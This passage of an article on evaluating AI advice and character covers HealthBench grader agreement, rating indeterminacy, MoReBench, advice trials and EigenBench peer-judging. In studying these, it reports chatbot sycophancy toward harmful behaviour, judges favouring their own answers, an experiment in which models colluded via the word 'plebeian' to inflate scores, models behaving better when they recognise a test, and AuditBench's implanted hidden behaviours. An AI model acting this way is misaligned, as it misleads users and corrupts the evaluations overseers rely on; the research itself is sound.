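The specific criteria can catch errors that the general ones miss. For 2,065 of the questions, a physician named a false or harmful claim to avoid, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 22 percent of the overviews made such a claim, as did 28 percent of those that had passed the general check for factual errors. Some of these penalties may reflect one physician's view, but dropping them all for lack of a second opinion would be a mistake.

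### How closely physicians agreed

Physicians applied the consensus criteria to 29,511 model replies, with about two physicians grading each reply. HealthBench uses macro-F1 to measure their agreement. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of replies that both graders marked "met", divided by the total number of "met" marks they gave. Macro-F1 is the average of that figure and the equivalent figure for "not met".

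In a sample of 3,000 of these replies, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians and 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, close to the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.1. These numbers look higher than they are, because unrelated verdicts would score about 0.5. If both graders say "met" equally often, the conversion to kappa is simple:

kappa = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

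By this formula, kappa was about 0.36 between physicians and 0.41 between GPT-4.1 and a physician. The NeurIPS committees' decisions had a kappa of about 0.34. Physicians who agree that replies should express the right amount of uncertainty may still disagree about whether a particular reply does.

GPT-4.1's small lead doesn't show that it understands medicine better than a physician, because it may make fewer random errors. If physicians' errors are independent, then by the square-root rule a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.60 with a single physician, and a macro-F1 of about 0.80. GPT-4.1 scored well below that. The comparison covers only the consensus criteria, although most of the points come from specific ones.

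Other medical benchmarks have reported closer matches between model judges and physicians. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two separate groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about whether replies met the criteria. The benchmark's model judge had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group's decisions and 0.808 against the other's. Its conversations and criteria differ from HealthBench's, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean its judge is better.

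### Scores and newer versions

In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59.8 percent on the full benchmark, 31.6 percent on a harder subset and 92.8 percent on the consensus criteria. The consensus score left little room to measure improvement.

Models have also outscored physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who wrote replies without AI scored lowest in tests from September 2024, though they could improve replies from that period's models by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians without any help.

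The models may have given better answers, but a checklist also favours replies that cover many points. A doctor who writes three sentences because they expect to see the patient tomorrow will miss many criteria. Agnoli and colleagues found that longer overviews scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.14.

OpenAI released a harder test, *HealthBench Professional*, in April 2026. It uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as consulting on a patient's care or writing documents. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each task. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), the scoring penalizes length and the model judge is the newer GPT-5.4.

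In September 2026, Vellum listed length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. But LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on this test aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra's lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that it gives better medical help than Anthropic's models.

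### When several ratings are defensible

HealthBench's graders have to choose between "met" and "not met", even when both seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such forced choices can make people seem to disagree when they don't, and can lead developers to select the wrong model judge. More than one rating can seem reasonable because the rater lacks context or because the instructions don't fully define the quality being rated.

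Suppose ten people rate three chatbot replies as harmful or acceptable. Reply B advises a user to stop speaking to her sister for a while. This advice would be harmful if the sister is her main support and acceptable if the sister is abusive, but the conversation doesn't show which is true. All ten notice this and think either rating is defensible. The developer wants to block any reply that most raters think could reasonably be called harmful.

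| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, one choice | 10 harmful | 4 harmful, 6 acceptable | 10 acceptable |
| Raters, every defensible choice | 10 harmful | 10 both | 10 acceptable |
| Judge 1, one choice | Harmful | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Judge 1, every defensible choice | Harmful | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Judge 2, one choice | Harmful | Harmful | Acceptable |
| Judge 2, every defensible choice | Harmful | Both | Acceptable |

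When each rater can make only one choice, two raters picked at random agree about Reply B only 47 percent of the time, although all ten hold the same opinion of it. Judge 1 matches the majority on all three replies and Judge 2 on only two, so the developer would select Judge 1, but Judge 1 would let Reply B through. When everyone marks every defensible choice, Judge 2 matches the raters on all three replies and blocks the two that the developer wants to block.

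Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected using every acceptable rating. An earlier version of the paper describes a test on toxic comments in which the best of eight judges came seventh when ranked using forced choices.

The human half of this evidence is partly hypothetical, because the datasets contained only people's forced choices and the researchers modelled which other ratings those people would have accepted. They varied how often someone who chose a negative rating, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. When this was rare, the best of the forced-choice measures did almost as well as the new method. The gap became large once it happened about 20 to 30 percent of the time. The study didn't measure how often it happens with real raters.

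The remedies take fairly little effort. A developer can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If the developer already has a large set of forced choices, they can ask raters for both kinds of answer on a small part of it. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete data.

Real disagreements would remain even if raters marked every score they considered defensible. Three psychiatrists scored mental-health replies for boundaries. Expert B considered both a 2 and a 4 defensible and could have marked both, while Experts A and C might each have marked only their own score. The developer would then know that A and C disagreed about the standard.

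### Moral advice without a medical profession

Doctors can use clinical evidence and professional guidelines when they write criteria. There is no comparable authority on whether to lend a brother money, although some professions cover parts of personal life. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build, which includes difficult relationships and everyday stress as well as emergencies.

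*MoReBench* (2025) applies the rubric method to moral questions. Fifty-three moral philosophy experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, at least 20 for each. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In others, the AI itself must decide how to act. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

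The criteria mostly concern reasoning, such as whether the model identifies the relevant considerations and explains how it weighs them. The expert gives each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important), and a second expert reviews the list. The main results are grades for the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Some companies release only a summary of that reasoning, so the grades aren't strictly comparable between models.

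Two experts separately applied the criteria to replies by three models and agreed with a kappa of 0.75, about twice the figure for HealthBench's physicians. This doesn't mean that philosophers agree more about ethics than doctors do about medicine, because HealthBench's consensus criteria are broad, whereas *MoReBench* told its experts to write objective criteria that each cover a single point. Two philosophers can agree that a reply mentions the friend's feelings without agreeing on how much those feelings matter.

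The model judge did worse. A kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.88, while *MoReBench*'s judge scored 0.76. The 0.76 is conservative because it is the judge's lowest score across five groups of replies. Reporting the lowest score also helps reveal a judge that is less accurate on one company's models, which matters when a model judge may be grading its own maker's products.

*MoReBench* also tested whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. In 30 cases, one group of experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for a randomly chosen side. A second group wrote high-quality arguments for the other side. The criteria distinguished the three levels of quality, but the high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions received similar average scores (0.53 and 0.55).

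This is encouraging, since a rubric that punished one side would be measuring agreement with its author. But the average could hide biases that favour different sides in different cases. The experts were also all trained in moral philosophy, so they may value an explicit weighing of principles more than a priest or a grandmother would. More than half of them were from the United States.

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that compared advice from language models with crowdsourced human advice. The models were more sycophantic, meaning they told people what they wanted to hear. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that chatbots tended to go along even with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour.

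The crowd's bluntness isn't necessarily better, as the relationship-advice forum showed, and a comparison with a crowd can't show how the models would compare with counsellors or ethicists. But the comparison does give a reason to distrust the user's approval as a measure of advice, because someone who has treated a friend badly may give the highest rating to the reply that excuses that behaviour.

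But *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. This gives some support to grading reasoning, as *MoReBench* does, although bad advice can also come with a persuasive justification.

### Whether people fare better

The rubrics record what experts expect to help, and testing those expectations requires following the people who receive the advice. Even in medicine, their outcomes can differ from benchmark results. The University of Oxford describes a large study in which members of the public used language models to identify health conditions and decide what to do. The models did very well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but the people using them did no better than people who relied on traditional methods.

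*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of personal advice that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about their wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later.

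To keep the trial's participants safe, clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors wrote rubrics and graded sample replies. The researchers trained a small model on the results, and it distinguished safe replies from harmful ones with 96 percent accuracy. During the trial, the model screened every message, and the system replaced any it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09 percent of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful.

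About 76 percent of the people who had discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 percent of the control group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. More than 60 percent followed the advice even when the stakes were high. Yet people who got personal advice had slightly lower wellbeing than the control group immediately after the conversation, and there was no clear difference at the follow-up (an estimated −0.02 on the study's combined wellbeing score, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04).

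Among people who received personal advice, those who followed it gave it ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for how much better it had made them feel than those who didn't, and their measured wellbeing improved more. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. A developer who looked only at the people receiving personal advice could therefore have reached a much more favorable conclusion.

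Comparing everyone who was randomly assigned to each kind of conversation avoids this problem. This comparison also shows why the share of people who follow advice is a poor measure of its quality. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them.

The trial doesn't show that personal advice is useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial couldn't test whether either conversation was better than none. General wellbeing may also be the wrong outcome to measure. Someone who follows good advice to leave a bad job could feel worse for months, and good advice about back pain may not make a person happier overall.

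Longer studies also find that early reactions can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people through a month of conversations. Relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel more positive at first, but that faded, and the chatbots had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional issues ended the month with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

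In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to groups that talked to ChatGPT about different topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Emotional support from AI was better only for people who chose it, but it shifted preferences even among those who didn't. People's growing willingness to confide in a chatbot is poor evidence that it gives good advice, since using the chatbot helped produce that willingness.

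*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reported a better result for Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. Its randomised trial analysed everyone assigned to the app, including people who hardly used it. The app appeared to improve positive feelings such as calm and vigour, but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. A single question about whether users felt better might not have shown that difference.

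None of these trials tested whether advice that experts rate highly works better than advice they rate poorly. Kumar and colleagues asked experienced advisers to predict which replies would have more long-term benefit, but didn't follow the people who asked for help. A developer could collect several harmless replies to each request, have counsellors rate them, and randomly give each consenting user a highly or poorly rated one. Months later, an interviewer who didn't know which reply the user received could ask whether the loan was repaid, whether the brothers were still speaking, and whether the user would make the same decision again.

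## Models judging one another's character in EigenBench

Kindness, honesty and loyalty to a stated set of values are parts of a chatbot's character, and judging them takes many conversations. A single reply can contain good advice without showing that the chatbot is kind. Psychologists think of human character in a similar way, and *Accurate Personality Judgment* defines personality traits as patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour that are relatively consistent over time and across situations.

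People would need a long time to read thousands of conversations, and they might disagree about what counts as kind. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another's character instead. It uses no correct answers and gives more weight to judges whose own behaviour the other judges rate highly.

### From comparisons to a score

EigenBench starts with a constitution, a written list of criteria describing one set of values. Chang and colleagues wrote constitutions for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology (an environmental philosophy). One kindness criterion favours the reply that seems to come from real caring rather than a show of concern.

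Two models answer the same question, usually one from the Reddit forum AskReddit, without seeing the constitution. A judge model reads the constitution, comments on each answer separately, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It isn't told which models wrote the answers. Each comparison runs in both orders, and if the judge's preference reverses, the result counts as a tie. The comments help reduce order effects. GPT-4.1 Nano picked whichever answer came first in 42 percent of pairs when it didn't write comments and in 24 percent when it did.

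A statistical model then converts each judge's verdicts into its trust in every model, which is roughly the chance that the judge would call that model's answer the best of all. Each judge's trust adds up to 1. Finally, an algorithm called EigenTrust, designed for rating members of computer networks, combines the judges' opinions:

score of model j = sum over all judges i of (score of judge i × judge i's trust in model j)

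The equation defines the scores in terms of themselves, but a computer can solve it by starting with equal scores and recalculating until they stop changing. Here is an invented example with three models.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If all three judges count equally, A scores 0.37, B scores 0.53 and C scores 0.10, so B wins. In the next round, those scores become the judges' weights. C's high rating of B now has little effect, and the scores become 0.46 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.10 for C. Further rounds don't change these scores, so A wins.

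This is an improvement if C is a poor judge. But suppose that A and B both rate flattery as kindness, that A flatters the most, and that only C distinguishes the two. C's own replies are curt, so even C rates them low. The table would be the same, and the weighting would have removed the best judge's influence.

Chang and colleagues assume that a model that fits the constitution better is also better at judging whether others fit it. They think this is probably true of kindness but may not be of plain speaking. It could be false for kindness too, since a gruff person may be quick to spot insincerity.

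### Personas, people and science questions

For each constitution, eight models from 2025 produced about 30,000 comparisons. On kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with about 17 percent of the total trust, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with about 9 percent. An equal share would have been 12.5 percent.

To find out whether models have dispositions that persist when their instructions change, Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each, such as "empathetic" and "corporate". The underlying model accounted for 21 percent of the variation in the 25 kindness scores, and they attribute the other 79 percent to the persona. The 21 percent is weaker evidence of such dispositions than it looks, because the underlying model would still account for about 17 percent on average if the scores were shuffled at random. That chance figure would be lower if the personas had similar effects on every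 model. The percentages also depend on which personas are used, since adding a cruel one would increase the persona's share.

A test on a model that was changed in a known way is more convincing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a "loving" constitution, the lowest of six entries on a scale where 1500 is average. A version that other researchers had trained on the same constitution scored 1573, and the original model scored 1579 with the constitution in its prompt. The judges clearly detected the change, but they may have been responding partly to the constitution's wording, because a model trained on a constitution can learn to repeat the phrases its judges look for.

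Seven people, including some of the paper's authors, also compared replies for kindness. Chang and colleagues measured the distance between two judges' trust scores on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (completely different). They report an average distance of 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. However, the average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, the average is about 0.37, so the models were closer to the people, on average, than the people were to one another.

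This doesn't make the models better judges of kindness. Each person gave only about 400 verdicts, so the human scores are noisier, and that noise pushes two people's scores further apart than a person's and a model's. A judge who trusted all eight models equally might also have come fairly close to everyone.

Chang and colleagues then tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. It placed the four weakest models correctly but ranked the third-best model eighth. This is good evidence that agreement between judges can reveal knowledge when questions have correct answers, but weaker evidence that it can reveal kindness, since judges may agree about kindness because they have the same taste.

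### Estimating knowledge from agreement alone

Anthropologists faced a similar problem when they asked people about their culture without knowing the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both what each person knows and what the answers are. Their approach, cultural consensus theory, weights people by how well they agree with others, whereas EigenBench weights models by how highly others rate their behaviour.

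The theory makes three assumptions. Everyone shares one answer key, people answer independently, and each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. Someone who doesn't know guesses. Suppose A knows a share D(A) of the answers to some yes-or-no questions and B knows a share D(B). Both know the answer with probability D(A) × D(B), and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. This gives:

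D(A) × D(B) = 2 × (share of questions on which A and B match) − 1

Call the right-hand side AB. Three people provide three such equations, which is enough to work out what each of them knows:

D(A) = √(AB × AC / BC)

Suppose three models answer 100 questions about which of two replies is kinder, and each question has a correct answer. A and B each answer 40 questions reliably and guess on the other 60, getting half of those right, so each gets 70 right in total. C answers 80 reliably and gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, A and B match on 58 questions, and each of them matches C on 66. AB is then 0.16, AC and BC are both 0.32, and the formula gives the correct shares. Suppose instead that A and B still get 70 right each, but both tend to favor flattering replies, so they make mostly the same mistakes and match on 90 questions.

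| Model | Answers it knows | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 89% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 89% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 36% |

C's vote would outweigh A's and B's combined if the estimates were correct. Because they are mistaken, A and B overrule C on more than 20 questions that C got right.

Romney and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Estimates based only on matches between students' answers correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on their real scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It got the remaining question wrong, which asked whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and most students had wrongly said yes.

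The theory includes a check on its assumptions. If there is one shared answer key, a single pattern should explain most of the agreement. When 24 people in Guatemala sorted diseases into contagious and not contagious, one pattern explained 69 percent of the variation and the next only 8 percent. When they sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, the two largest patterns explained 23 and 20 percent, so Romney and colleagues concluded that there was no shared set of beliefs on that question.

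This check can detect rival camps among the judges, but it can't distinguish a mistake they all make from knowledge they all share. It also can't detect the flattery in the example, because with only three judges the equations always have an exact solution.

Model judges may fall into groups that judge differently. When Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures, the judges ranged from secular figures, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis, and their judgments differed along that range even though they all used the same constitution on kindness. EigenBench allows for such differences when it estimates each judge's trust, but it then combines the judgments into one score, so a developer should also look at each group's separate ranking.

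### Whether model judges make independent mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them in similar ways, so their errors may not be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

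Researchers can convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a larger panel would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. The panel was right 72 percent of the time, no better than its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

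Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items that divided people. Some of the shared errors could therefore be defensible readings that most of the models preferred. That would still be a problem for a measure of character, because the models' preferred reading would count as everyone's.

Newer models don't judge more independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies with a known better answer. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The cause is uncertain, but a common kind of preference training doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it slightly reduced the correlation between smaller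 models' errors.

Independent judges improve a panel only if they are also accurate enough. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Models may also favour their own answers. EigenBench allows a model to judge pairs that include its own answer. If C in the three-model example gave itself a trust of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its score would rise from 0.10 to 0.33, even if the other models' trust in it stayed the same.

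A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a model ranked its own medical answer with how outside judges ranked the same answer. Every model was more favourable to itself and to other models in its family, even when it didn't know who had written each answer. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8 percent, so hiding them offers little protection.

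The evidence is mixed on whether judges favor models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) corrected for quality in a similar way and found no family preference among three answer generators. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research that found same-family preference even when judges followed a rubric.

Deliberate collusion is easier to demonstrate. Chang and colleagues told some models to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The colluders' scores rose quickly as more models colluded, but the honest models kept roughly the same scores relative to one another.

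A developer can exclude each model's verdicts on its own answers, but this doesn't remove biases that the models share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' common mistakes. EigenBench can also give human judges a fixed share of the weight, which the models' verdicts can't reduce. Both remedies depend on people who know what the constitution means, and those people can share errors too, as the discussion of TASTE showed.

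### How psychologists check judgments of personality

According to W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, many psychologists avoided asking whether one person's view of another's character is accurate for about 30 years, because they couldn't see who was entitled to say which judgment was right. David Funder helped revive the research by treating a judgment like a personality test, which researchers can check against several kinds of imperfect evidence.

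In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) describe three ways to assess observers' ratings of someone's personality: whether observers agree with one another, whether they agree with the person's own view, and whether their ratings predict behaviour. They combined studies covering 44,178 people and found that observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

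Agreement between observers can be misleading here too. Blackman and Funder showed people between 5 and 30 minutes of video of a stranger. With longer viewing, the correlation between two observers barely changed (0.24 to 0.26), while the correlation with the stranger's self-description, used as a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.21 to 0.27. The usual explanation is that observers agree early on because their first impressions rest on shared stereotypes.

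EigenBench scores agree poorly with models' self-ratings. When Chang and colleagues asked the eight models to rate themselves on kindness, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but came sixth in EigenBench's ranking, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself lowest but came third. Self-ratings correlated with EigenBench scores at 0.39 for kindness, −0.35 for conservatism and 0.08 for deep ecology, none of which is distinguishable from zero with so few models. The poor agreement may be due more to the self-ratings than to the judges, since training can teach a model to sound modest or confident.

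Chang and colleagues also repeated the kindness test with other kinds of conversation, which is closer to predicting behaviour. The table gives five models' scores on AskReddit questions, requests that volunteers had made to a chatbot, and invented moral dilemmas.

| Model | AskReddit | Chatbot requests | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1568 | 1543 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1460 | 1538 |
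| GPT-4.1 | 1478 | 1403 | 1433 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1559 | 1493 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1448 | 1468 |

Scores on AskReddit correlated at 0.76 with scores on the dilemmas but at only 0.44 with scores on the chatbot requests, where Grok 4 rose from fourth to second. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only five models. The same models also judged each time, so if they favor the same style, the scores would vary less than the models' conduct does.

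Funder's realistic accuracy model, published in 1995, helps explain why a rating might not carry over. For a judgment to be accurate, the person must do something relevant to the trait, and the judge must be able to observe it, notice it and interpret it correctly. Someone's courage may not show until there is a fire. In EigenBench, many comparisons on deep ecology ended in ties because few AskReddit questions were relevant to it. A developer can't learn much about a chatbot's honesty from conversations in which it has no reason to lie.

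People also hide behaviour that others disapprove of, and Connelly and Ones give this as one reason traits such as agreeableness are hard to judge. A chatbot that behaves better when it recognises a test would be hard to judge for the same reason.

### Whether a trained trait carries over

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a trait into a model and then measuring what the model does. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote constitutions describing an agent that is cautious with money and other resources, and trained four models to act as though the constitution were always in their prompt. They defined the right amount of caution with a formula. Under this formula, the agent values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it should prefer a guaranteed $40. But it should turn down a guaranteed $5 for a 75 percent chance of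 $600. The formula gives a correct answer for each choice, so nobody has to judge whether the model seems cautious.

The training used open-ended situations, but the models also became more cautious on the main test, which used menus of gambles with stated probabilities. The researchers then changed the format again, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained directly on menus. For two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better.

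In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over unevenly, extending strongly to computing time but more weakly to saving lives. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every gamble designed to test the exact degree of caution. A judge who rated it "risk-averse" would have been right but would have missed this error. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, a side effect that a test of caution alone wouldn't have revealed.

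Developers increasingly use automated audits for traits that have no formula. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, which uses AI agents to create test environments for other models, and Bloom, which generates tests of almost any behavioural trait without needing ground-truth labels. These tools can put a model in many more situations than a list of Reddit questions. Another project searches for kinds of requests that reliably make a model act out of character. EigenBench could miss such failures because it averages over scenarios, so a model that is cruel in one conversation in a thousand would still score well.

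Audit scores need human checks as well. Reviewers can grade a sample of transcripts without seeing the automated scores, and the developer can calculate agreement separately for each trait. High agreement would show that the automated judge scores transcripts much as people do, but it wouldn't show that the model behaves the same way outside the audit. Anthropic has worked on that problem by measuring how easily Petri's transcripts can be told apart from real use. It has also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours, so an auditor's findings can be compared with a known answer.

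A developer could directly test whether honesty ratings predict behavior by having judges rate several models from ordinary conversations, then giving each model a programming task it can't complete. If the ratings measure honesty, and honesty in conversation carries over to programming, the models with higher ratings should admit failure more often.
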